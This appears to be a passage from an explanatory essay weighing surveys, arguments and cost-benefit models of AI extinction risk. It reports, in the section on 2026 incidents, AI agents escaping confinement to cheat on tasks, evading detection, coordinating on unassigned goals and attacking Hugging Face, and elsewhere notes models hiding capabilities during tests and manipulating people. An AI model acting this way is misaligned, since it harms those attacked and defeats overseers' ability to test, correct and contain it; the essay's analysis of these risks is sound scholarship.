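*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict all this. In the summer of 2024, the team at University College London asked 4,260 researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 percent named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11 percent), misuse (10 percent) and misinformation (9 percent). Separately, 87 percent said that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly think of AI as a "normal technology",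 and they call the result a corrective to the attention given to extinction.

### Why the surveys disagree

Much of the contradiction comes from differences between the questions. A researcher asked to name only one worry may choose misinformation, which is already happening, and still believe that AI has a 5 percent chance of ending humanity. Grace and colleagues found this pattern among their own respondents when they asked how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86 percent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, while a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked in the middle.

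So the UCL result shows that extinction isn't foremost in most researchers' minds, but not that 97 percent of them think it unlikely. Even if one adds everyone who named alignment and control, advanced AI or disempowerment, the total is at most about 10 percent.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They think it treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and conceals those researchers' uncertainty. The 2023 survey supports the second point. Its respondents gave machines a 50 percent chance of being able to do every *task* better than people by 2047, but the same chance for every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the dates for nearly the same event were 69 years apart. If wording can change a date that much, a difference of a few percentage points in estimates of extinction risk means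 very little.

The teams also sampled different people. Grace's team invited authors from six top venues, while O'Donovan's wrote to nearly 100,000 researchers with papers on a preprint server, including scientists who use AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Concerns also varied with beliefs about AGI. Among UCL respondents who considered AGI inevitable, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who didn't.

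Most of the people invited to either survey did not respond. The UCL team had a response rate of 7.6 percent and assumes some self-selection. About one in seven of the roughly 20,000 people invited to Grace's 2023 survey took part. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined because of how it framed its questions, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many sceptics did the same, the results exaggerate the field's concern. Grace and colleagues checked for this and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. Their check could reveal a shortage of senior researchers, for example, but not a shortage of sceptics spread evenly across the groups.

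Before an event at Harvard University, the organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of Grace's question, and the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Self-selection probably affected this result, since people who attend an event about extinction from AI are unlikely to be a random sample. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth in AI abilities than staff at frontier companies. Company staff see unreleased systems, but they also work among colleagues who chose their career because they believed AI would transform the world. It is hard to say which influence matters more.

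Opinion may have moved since these surveys. In 2023, 35 percent of Grace's respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39 percent said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Researchers might support a slowdown because they worry about jobs or surveillance, so we can't infer from their support how likely they think extinction is.

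### The case that the risk is tiny or a distraction

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues make one of the more detailed cases that the risk is tiny. All four are AI researchers, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible, then ask how it could kill everyone. They say that species have wiped out others by competing for resources, hunting or changing the environment. They argue that AI can't do any of these by itself, because it relies on people to mine its metals, make its chips and run its power stations. In their view, a superintelligence would understand this and protect humanity, much as people have reason to protect the plants that produce their oxygen.

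Before machines could do without people, somebody would have to automate the whole chain from mines to data centres. Richards and colleagues expect this to take a long time because robotics lags far behind software. They regard each major step as a chance for people to notice the danger and intervene.

This is a good reason to doubt that extinction could follow within days of some breakthrough. But the dependence protects people only while it lasts, and a system that planned ahead could cooperate with them until it no longer needed them. Häggström points out that an AI system without robots could still hire or manipulate people to act for it. Richards and colleagues also consider manipulation, and recommend teaching the public to recognise it, as companies train staff to recognise fraudulent emails. That seems a weak defence against a system much better at persuasion than any human fraudster.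 A checkpoint is also useful only if people notice it and can agree to stop there.

In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) are more worried about the effect of the debate. They begin with a Buddhist tale about a hare who is hit by a falling fruit, decides the earth is ending and sets off a stampede. They argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, particularly to disadvantaged groups. They also see a conflict of interest when technology leaders dominate debates about the ethics of their own products. They further object that nobody can base the odds of extinction on actual cases, as an actuary would. On this point they quote Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is among the people most convinced that the danger is real.

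Financial interests can bias people towards playing down the danger as well as exaggerating it. Whether concern about extinction crowds out concern about bias or surveillance is an empirical question, and the answer doesn't change the size of the risk. It also matters little to Dana, because governments have to divide limited attention among many problems, while Dana only has to decide whether to keep doing one job. The absence of data is the most serious of the three objections, although it undermines confident optimism as much as confident alarm. Jecker and colleagues don't claim that the risk is zero, and they end by recommending that people take it seriously alongside the other problems.

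In a June 2023 editorial, *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" because AI poses risks today. The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the editors had overlooked a basic rule of safety: the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms treat many people for heart attacks they turn out not to have, because sending home one person who is having a heart attack would be far worse. Similarly, mistaken warnings about extinction would waste some effort, but wrongly dismissing the danger could lead to everyone's death. Price concludes that dismissing the danger requires much stronger evidence than taking it seriously does, and that *Nature*'s editors couldn't have had that evidence when leading scientists disagreed.

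Price's rule works well against outright dismissal of extinction risk. It is less useful against a critic who wants to spend 2 percent of the safety budget on extinction instead of 50 percent, because it covers when to examine a risk but not how much to do about it.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks on their own, for example by using software and the internet. In 2026, several did things nobody had asked for, most prominently when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Bengio writes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that agents escaped confinement to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated to pursue goals nobody had set.

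Bengio hypothesises that AI systems misbehave because of how developers train them. A model first learns to imitate enormous amounts of human writing, most of it by people who were pursuing goals. Developers then train it by trial and error, adjusting the network so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. On his account, the resulting model behaves as if it were seeking rewards, even when the most effective way to get one is to cheat, and larger models trained for longer are better at finding such shortcuts. He infers that misbehaviour could become more severe as models improve, unless developers change how they train them.

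The incidents make one step in the argument for extinction risk more credible by showing that AI systems can develop aims their developers didn't intend and get around the barriers meant to contain them. The Hugging Face attack also casts doubt on the idea of natural checkpoints, because OpenAI learned of it from the victim.

But the agents weren't trying to kill anyone, and nothing suggests that they could have survived a determined effort to shut them down. Axios reported that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development afterwards. To cause extinction, AI systems would have to defeat that kind of response worldwide and then keep running without human help. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described a scenario in which agents get closer to this by earning money, buying their own computing power and spreading across networks. None of the incidents went nearly that far.

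Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much the incidents should change anyone's estimate. It says that

new odds = old odds × (chance of such incidents if AI will cause extinction ÷ chance of such incidents if it won't)

The ratio in brackets can't be very large, because we would expect accidents even in a world where people eventually learn to control AI. Suppose the incidents are twice as likely in a world heading for extinction. Someone who began at 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19, should move to odds of 2 to 19, or 9.5 percent, and someone who began at 0.38 percent should move to about 0.76 percent. Both have good reason to be more worried, but their estimates still differ by a factor of more than 12.

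### Why nobody has a reliable number

Analysts estimate familiar risks by counting past cases. Insurers, for example, know how often houses burn down because many have. Humanity has never gone extinct, so there are no past cases to count, and its long survival is little evidence about the risk from a technology that didn't exist until recently.

Engineers often estimate the risk of an accident in a new machine by dividing the accident into steps, estimating the probability of each step and multiplying. Suppose that extinction from AI requires five things to happen. If each has a 60 percent chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the total is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. At 80 percent each, the total is about 33 percent, and at 40 percent each it is about 1 percent. Reasonable people could easily disagree by that much at every step, which would make their totals differ by a factor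 of 32. The choice of steps matters too, since an analyst who adds more conditions can make almost any event look improbable.

The remaining evidence is expert judgement. Weather forecasters become accurate because they find out every day whether they were right, but people forecasting extinction can't get that feedback in time to learn from it. The 88 forecasters who gave 0.38 percent had been accurate on short-term political and economic questions. AI specialists in the same project gave a median of 3 percent. The forecasters also gave AI only about a 2 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it got there that year. Underestimating AI's abilities doesn't prove that they underestimated the risk of extinction, but it is a reason not to treat their figure as the safe default.

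Many published figures can't be compared. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent without naming a period. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70 percent within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of DeepMind thinks the chance is at least 10 percent, which he calls "ridiculously high". According to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, but that phrase can't be compared with a percentage.

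Other surveys cover much smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts a financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, and a single severe hurricane can cause a loss that large. The 272 experts surveyed judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years.

Estimates of the risk run from under 1 percent to 80 percent, but researchers can still use them by stating exactly what each estimate covers, including the period and the conditions, and then asking which decisions would be the same across the whole range. A precaution that takes little effort, for example, may be worth taking whether the risk is 0.4 percent or 40 percent. This is better than choosing a single figure, because researchers will be tempted to pick one that makes their own work acceptable, and the range is wide enough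 for everyone to find one.

Where a decision does need a single figure, the average of the plausible estimates is usually a better guide than the most popular one. Imagine a researcher who is 90 percent sure that the sceptics are right and the risk is one in 10,000, but who gives a 10 percent chance to colleagues who put it at 10 percent. The researcher's own estimate should be

(0.9 × 0.01%) + (0.1 × 10%) ≈ 1%

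which is a hundred times the sceptics' figure. For the same reason, the *mean* answer to the first of Grace's three extinction questions, 16 percent, may be more relevant than the median of 5 percent. The mean is also more sensitive to a few wild answers, so the method works only if each view gets no more weight than its evidence deserves. Otherwise anyone could frighten the world by announcing a large number.

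Dana's 10 percent is well within the range of informed opinion, and roughly half of the researchers in Grace's surveys gave an answer at least as high. It is a defensible guess, but Dana would be wrong to present it as a measurement.

### A limit of three in a million

Scientists had an earlier reason to ask how much risk to humanity is too much during the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether the heat of an atomic explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If each fusion released enough energy to set off more, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical work, soon found this extremely unlikely.

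Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, later set out the reasoning in a report called LA-602. It is dated 1946, a year after the first test, although the main calculations came earlier. They compared the energy that fusion would add to a patch of hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. The reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss, and they found that the loss was always greater, however hot the air became. Still, as Häggström notes, the report's last sentence says that the complicated argument and poor experimental evidence make further work "highly desirable".

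Arthur Compton, who directed part of the project, reportedly would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. This account comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959 and wrote that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe later rejected the story, and no known document contains such a calculation. LA-602 doesn't give a probability. If the story is true, it is a little suspicious that the answer fell just under the limit, because people who want to go ahead have a motive to stop checking once they get a result low enough to proceed.

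The world had about 2.3 billion people at the time, so three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton weighed that against a war that killed tens of millions and the possibility that Germany would build the bomb first. He had a much stronger reason to accept the risk than a company has for releasing a product a year earlier, yet his reported limit was less than one 30,000th of Dana's estimate.

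### Colliders, reactors and aircraft

Physicists faced a similar question in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to open a new particle collider in New York. Some people feared that it could create a strangelet, a hypothetical kind of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself. Two groups of physicists judged the machine safe. One group put the risk below one in 50 million because cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars.

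Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, found such a bound much less reassuring than it sounded. In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), he multiplied it by the world's population of 6 billion and got 120 expected deaths. The other group's most cautious bound allowed for 60,000. No laboratory would get permission for an experiment that it expected to kill 120 bystanders. Kent argued that to be consistent with ordinary radiation policy, the risk could be no more than about one in a thousand trillion per year, even if future generations counted for nothing. He objected that the physicists had called their numbers small enough without first asking how small they had to be. He didn't claim that the collider was dangerous, and there were strong theoretical reasons to think it safe.

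Regulators of more ordinary hazards decide in advance how much risk is too much. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. Aviation authorities in the United States and Europe require the probability of a failure that would destroy an airliner to be no more than about one in a billion per hour of flight. Price more simply compares the number of serious accidents with the number of commercial flights and gets about one accident per 10 million flights. He suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk from AI that could threaten the species.

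The computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts a far higher risk. In 2023 he proposed that everyone has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction they would accept in exchange for the benefits of advanced AI, and he put his own at 2 percent. Häggström explains that Aaronson thinks this risk is worth taking for the hope that AI will save humanity from the other threats to its survival.

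| Source of the limit | Highest acceptable probability | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kent | 1 in a thousand trillion per year | Collider destroys the Earth |
| Aviation authorities | 1 in a billion per flight hour | Failure destroys an airliner |
| Price | 1 in 10 million | AI threatens the species |
| US nuclear regulator | 1 in a million per reactor per year | Large radioactive release |
| Compton, as reported | 3 in a million | Bomb destroys the Earth |
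| Aaronson | 2 in 100 | AI causes extinction |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because their units differ, but Dana's 10 percent is five times Aaronson's 2 percent and far above every other limit. The regulators' limits also apply to accidents that would kill hundreds or thousands of people, and a limit for extinction should presumably be stricter. To defend a looser limit, someone would have to argue that AGI offers much larger benefits than reactors and airliners do. Aaronson makes that kind of argument, and its strength depends on what the benefits are. Even if the argument is strong, a Faust parameter is a personal preference, and Aaronson's willingness to run a 2 percent risk doesn't mean that anyone else has consented to it.

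Most of the national security experts surveyed for the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) put the risk of a catastrophe from AI at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, supported the survey.

The running example shows what each limit would cost in time. Dana's estimate falls by half a percentage point for each year that the industry waits, so

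10% − (0.5% × *n*) = 2%

gives *n* = 16. Aaronson's limit would therefore mean a delay of 16 years. Compton's would mean waiting until about five hours before the end of the twentieth year. Nobody should believe in those five hours, which are a product of the invented straight line. The example does show that a person with Dana's beliefs who accepts even the most permissive limit in the table would have to oppose building superintelligence now.

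### Small risks and many releases

A risk can look negligible and still be unacceptable when it falls on everyone. Häggström considers a model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people:

0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths

He calls this a lot of corpses for one technical product. At Aaronson's 2 percent, the same sum gives 160 million.

Repetition is another problem. If a 2 percent risk is acceptable for one model, it seems equally acceptable for the next, and for every model from every competitor. Humanity survives *n* releases only if it survives each of them, so if the risks are independent,

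chance of survival = 0.98ⁿ

Humanity's chance of survival would be 50.3 percent after 34 releases and 49.3 percent after 35. At that point humanity would more likely be extinct than alive, even though every developer had respected the limit. Together, the largest companies release several models a year, so 35 releases wouldn't take long.

The risks from successive releases probably aren't independent. Many releases are small updates that add little danger, and surviving the first 20 would be some evidence that the method of building them is safe. But later models are more capable, so a good record with weak systems might be little evidence that strong ones are safe. A sensible rule would limit the total risk from all developers and count each release's risk toward that limit. To keep the total from 35 releases below 2 percent, each could carry a risk of about 0.06 percent, or one in 1,700.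 No company can set such a limit alone, because its rivals could use any part of the limit it left unused.

### When the multiplication goes wrong

Richards and colleagues compare the worry about extinction to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that people should bet on God's existence because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. This reasoning can justify almost anything, because if someone imagines an infinitely bad disaster, any probability above zero is enough to make it decisive.

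Enormous finite stakes cause similar trouble. Nick Bostrom estimated that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. If their lives count as much as present ones, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means 10 billion expected deaths. Häggström adds that some of Bostrom's larger estimates, which include people living in other galaxies, give trillions of expected deaths even at a probability of 10⁻³⁰. Anyone who acted on such sums could not justify even crossing a street. Tiny probabilities are also impossible to estimate. A figure of one in a trillion could easily be wrong by a factor of a million, which would make the expected number of deaths meaningless. For these reasons Häggström declines to call a one-in-a-million risk forbidden solely because of the 8,000 expected deaths among people alive today, though he thinks those deaths should count heavily.

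The objection has little force when the risk is 10 percent. That is about the chance of rolling a total of five with two dice, and people routinely deal sensibly with such odds. Few would board a plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing, and those who refused wouldn't be making Pascal's mistake. Ten percent of the people alive today is 820 million, so the argument doesn't depend on infinite stakes or on future people settling other galaxies. Even if Dana's estimate is 100 times too high, the expected number of deaths is still 8.2 million.

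Richards and colleagues also compare AI to asteroids, on which governments spend relatively little. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs arrives perhaps once in 100 million years, so the chance in any century is about one in a million. The comparison would be fair if the risk from AI were similarly small, but the two sides disagree about whether it is. A critic can still say that the evidence for Dana's 10 percent is poor, but that objection is unrelated to Pascal.

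### The burden of proof

When the evidence is this poor, the outcome often depends on who has to prove their case. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. Price recounts how NASA officials pushed back until the company's managers overruled their engineers. In effect, the engineers had to prove that the launch was dangerous, when NASA should have had to show that it was safe. The shuttle exploded, killing all seven people on board. NASA's management had aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the risk at about one in 100. The programme lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

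The episode is a warning about estimates from people under pressure to go ahead, and AI companies face a lot of it. They also have the best access to the relevant facts and receive much of the profit if all goes well. These are good reasons to place the burden on them. Aircraft manufacturers already bear a similar burden, because they must satisfy a regulator before their planes carry passengers.

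AI companies can't yet meet such a burden with the tests they run before release. Häggström gives two reasons. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the situations a model will meet in use. A sufficiently capable model might also recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do, so testers can trust the results only if they assume the model is honest, which is part of what they are trying to establish.

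For now, the burden of proof would work as a ban on superintelligence, but the ban need not be permanent, because proof doesn't require certainty. An aircraft manufacturer only has to show that a crash is improbable enough, which it supports with an analysis of how each part could fail. AI developers could aim for something similar, but they don't yet understand their own systems well enough to do such an analysis. That is a reason to do more safety research before building anything much more powerful.

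Kent's criticism of the collider physicists suggests that people should also agree on the limit before they see the estimate, and that at least some of those who judge the risk should have nothing to gain from the project. Dana's employer can't meet these conditions by announcing that its own staff find the risk acceptable. If the company thinks 10 percent overstates the risk, it needs evidence for a lower figure, because Dana's lack of proof for 10 percent doesn't show that the project is safe.

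Supporters of delay also bear a burden of proof, because people will die of diseases that AGI might have cured. Their burden is lighter, though, because people can end a mistaken delay once they discover the mistake, even though they can't reverse the deaths in the meantime. If launching AGI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

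## How to count the benefits and the cost of delay

One way of counting the benefits of advanced AI implies that even Scott Aaronson's limit of a 2 percent extinction risk is far too cautious. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that people alive today could expect to live longer if someone built superintelligence fairly soon, even at a high risk of extinction. The paper shocked some readers because Bostrom had done much to make human extinction a serious academic subject.

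Bostrom thinks developing AI is more like risky surgery for a fatal disease than like Russian roulette, which opponents often compare it to. Someone with severe heart disease might live a few more months without an operation. The operation could kill the patient today, but if it works, it adds many healthy years. Whether to have it, and when, depends on how dangerous it is, how much the patient would gain, and whether a better surgeon will be available soon. Bostrom thinks everyone is in a similar position. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century unless medicine changes radically. He hopes superintelligence would cure diseases and reverse ageing.

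Bostrom's calculations take a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who already exist or will exist regardless of what we choose. An impersonal view also counts possible future people, so the loss from extinction includes all the lives that would have followed. Bostrom leaves that view for later work. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that the world is a simulation. He says his results don't support any particular policy on their own.

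### Now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. Healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries have roughly a 0.07 percent chance of dying in any given year, and someone who kept that chance for life would live about 1,400 years on average. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would give everyone this low death rate if it didn't kill them. If *x* is the probability that it kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

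(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent.

This result depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If AI cured some diseases but didn't stop ageing, remaining life expectancy might rise only to 60 years. The condition would then be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, which holds only if *x* is below 33 percent. That limit rises to 67 percent if life after the launch is also twice as good.

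In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he picked 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, to make a point. He also objected to calling a 97 percent risk "acceptable", since the calculation shows only that life expectancy would rise. People care about more than life expectancy. Few would agree to a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, although it would leave their life expectancy unchanged.

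The sum also counts a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97 percent of people. A commenter asked who would accept a deal that killed 97 percent of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes. Both points are reasonable, but they mean that expected years of life can't settle whether to launch.

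### The best time to launch

Few people want to give up superintelligence forever. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban, seem to want it eventually. He therefore extends the model to ask how long to wait. If *p* is the risk at the time of launch, then

life expectancy = years lived before launch + (chance of living until launch × (1 − *p*) × 1,400)

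Waiting gives safety research time to reduce *p*, but some people die in the meantime. Roughly, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from the launch by more than a person's chance of dying that year.

Bostrom assumes that safety research removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk each year, so the gains shrink over time. If it removes 10 percent a year, the best time to launch under his formula is when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. Starting from a 50 percent risk, that takes just over nine years. A 10 percent starting risk is already below that level, so there is no reason to wait. Very fast and very slow progress both favour short delays, because fast progress soon lowers the risk enough to launch and slow progress lowers it too little to justify waiting.

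The best delay changes as Bostrom adds detail to the model. In the table, safety research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, and each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| What the model includes | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length of life only | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | No delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
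| Life is twice as good after launch | No delay | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years matter less to people who have many | No delay | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Giving less weight to later years favors a longer delay, because the centuries after a successful launch lose most of their value while the danger of dying soon counts almost as much as before. A better life after launch favors a shorter delay, because waiting keeps people in their current, worse life for longer. Risk aversion makes people more cautious about gambling the years they already have.

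Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers could then study the actual system instead of guessing about it. He therefore favors developing AGI quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it widely, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." During the pause, developers would launch early if the system kept passing safety tests and wait if it kept failing. With the tests he imagines, developers could identify a terrible system, but they usually couldn't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

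Bostrom's plan works only if the finished system stays confined while people study it. Agents much weaker than a superintelligence have already escaped from a research environment and attacked Hugging Face. The plan therefore depends on solving part of the safety problem before the pause begins.

The model also overstates the harm of short delays. To get a life expectancy of 40 years from a constant death rate, Bostrom has to assume that 2.5 percent of people die each year. In a population of 8.2 billion, that is 205 million deaths a year, but the real number is about 62 million. Most deaths occur among the old, so the average person can wait a few years at little risk. With the real death rate, the same formula implies that the best time to launch is when the risk is about 6 percent, instead of 19 percent. The difference is smaller for long delays, because today's population will die at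 a higher rate as it ages.

### The break-even point for Dana

Dana puts the extinction risk at 10 percent now and expects each year of delay to reduce it by half a percentage point. To see whether a one-year delay is worthwhile, suppose first that a successful launch would immediately end all deaths, whether from disease, ageing or accidents.

About 62 million people would die during the year of waiting. If the industry launched now instead, there would be a 90 percent chance of saving them, so the delay costs

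0.9 × 62 million ≈ 56 million expected lives

Each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths, so the delay saves lives on balance only if it reduces the risk by about 0.7 points (56 ÷ 82). Dana's half-point reduction would save 41 million expected lives, about 15 million too few. Waiting the full 20 years would eliminate the extinction risk on Dana's figures, but about 1.2 billion people would die in the meantime, more than the 820 million expected deaths from launching now.

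This is a serious argument for pressing on, and it doesn't depend on denying the danger. But a slightly more hopeful guess about the yearly value of safety research would reverse the answer, and nobody can estimate that value to within a fifth of a percentage point. The break-even point also falls as the initial risk rises, because people who die while waiting lose less if the launch would probably have killed them anyway. At Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate of 80 percent risk, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by just 0.15 percentage points.

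The assumption that success would end all deaths matters even more. If successful AI prevented only half of them, a year's delay would lose 28 million expected lives and save 41 million. On Dana's figures, delay saves more lives than it loses whenever AI would prevent fewer than about 73 percent of deaths.

More modest medical progress makes delay look better still, because the lives at stake are then of different lengths. Suppose AI could give each person who would otherwise die an average of ten more years. A year's delay would cost

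0.9 × 62 million × 10 ≈ 560 million years of life

The half-point reduction in risk would save 41 million people with an average of 40 years left, or about 1.6 billion years of life. That is nearly three times as many as the delay would lose. So Dana's argument for launching now depends on something close to a cure for ageing. Doubts about how quickly new treatments would reach patients matter less, because a year's delay pushes the whole schedule back by a year, however slow the rollout is.

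Medicine might also improve without superintelligence. If ordinary research and narrower AI systems reduced deaths by a little over a quarter, the delay would be worthwhile on Dana's figures even if superintelligence could prevent all the remaining deaths. Bostrom agrees that medical progress could justify waiting. He thinks it might make sense to launch AGI in 50 years if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, since most of them could expect to live to see the launch. A commenter complained that he never estimated how likely such a breakthrough is. This is a significant omission from a paper about timing, because the harm from waiting depends on that likelihood.

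### Higher incomes and longer lives

AI companies often promise economic growth as well as cures, so it is worth asking how much extinction risk growth could justify. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises incomes by 10 percent a year, five times the usual American rate, but has a 1 percent chance of ending humanity in each year of use. The economist Charles Jones then works out when people should switch it off. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as

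value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk

By standard estimates, Americans value a year of life at around $250,000, and they consume about $40,000 a year each, so the left side is about 6. The right side is 10% ÷ 1%, or 10, so they should start using the AI. As they get richer, the left side rises because they have more to lose and extra money benefits them less. They should stop when the left side reaches 10.

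The answer therefore depends on how fast extra income loses its value. Economists often assume that every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. If so, people should run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a 33 percent chance of extinction. If extra income loses value faster, so that well-being approaches a ceiling, they should stop after about four and a half years, when they would be 57 percent richer and would have run a 4 percent total risk. Jones made up the 1 percent yearly risk, and the result is very sensitive to it. At 2 percent, the right side falls to 5, and people should never switch the AI on under either assumption.

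In a second model, the whole risk comes at the start. If well-being has a ceiling, Jones finds that 10 percent growth justifies a one-time extinction risk of at most 4.9 percent. Even infinite income would justify a risk of only about 7 percent. But if AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived for 200 years instead of 100, the limit would rise to 29 percent. Someone who can already buy almost anything gains little from more money, but can still gain a lot from another century of life. Jones adds that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units", because both change each person's chance of staying alive.

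Dana's 10 percent is well below the 29 percent limit but too high for growth alone to justify, at least if Jones is right that very rich people have little use for more money. A developer who thinks the risk is 10 percent therefore has to defend the work by its medical benefits. Even that defence would show only that building superintelligence now is better than never building it. Jones points out that waiting may be optimal if safety research can reduce the risk.

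### What to spend on safety

An alternative to waiting is to spend more money on reducing the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million that US agencies use as the value of a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth

1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

which is more than the country produces per person in a year. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a death rate of roughly 0.3 percent.

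How much society should spend depends on how well spending reduces the risk, as well as on how much society is willing to pay. Jones assumes in his main case that the extinction risk is 1 percent over the next decade, that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending a full year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. The best level of spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. Since these inputs are guesses, he also ran 10 million simulations with a wide range of values. The best level averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in a third of them, mainly those in which the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

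One percent of US GDP is about $850 per American per year. None of these figures includes the value of future generations, so even someone who fully accepts the case for speed has strong reasons to pay for safety. The biggest uncertainty is how much safety the money would buy. Extra billions could do little good if there were too few capable researchers to fund, or if companies ignored their findings.

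### Counting future people

On an impersonal view, caution matters far more than speed. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical waste*, observed that an advanced civilisation spread across many galaxies could support an immense number of happy people, so every year of delay in reaching that stage wastes an extraordinary number of possible lives. Although this seems to favour hurrying, he concluded that utilitarians should maximise safety.

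Delay loses only a small part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If a civilisation could last for a billion years, a year's delay would lose about a billionth of its total value. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would gain a hundredth of that value, which is worth a delay of 10 million years. In 2003 Bostrom thought person-affecting utilitarians should accept "a modified version" of this conclusion. The modification appears to be large, since most of the delays in his later models are shorter than 20 years.

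Dana doesn't have to think about other galaxies to reach the impersonal answer. The one-year delay fell about 15 million expected lives short. It also reduces by half a percentage point the chance that future people never exist, so it breaks even if

0.5% × number of future people counted = 15 million

which gives 3 billion. At current birth rates, that many people will be born in about 23 years. Alternatively, Dana could count all of the 10¹⁶ people who Bostrom thinks could live on Earth in the future, and give each of them less than a millionth of the weight of a living person.

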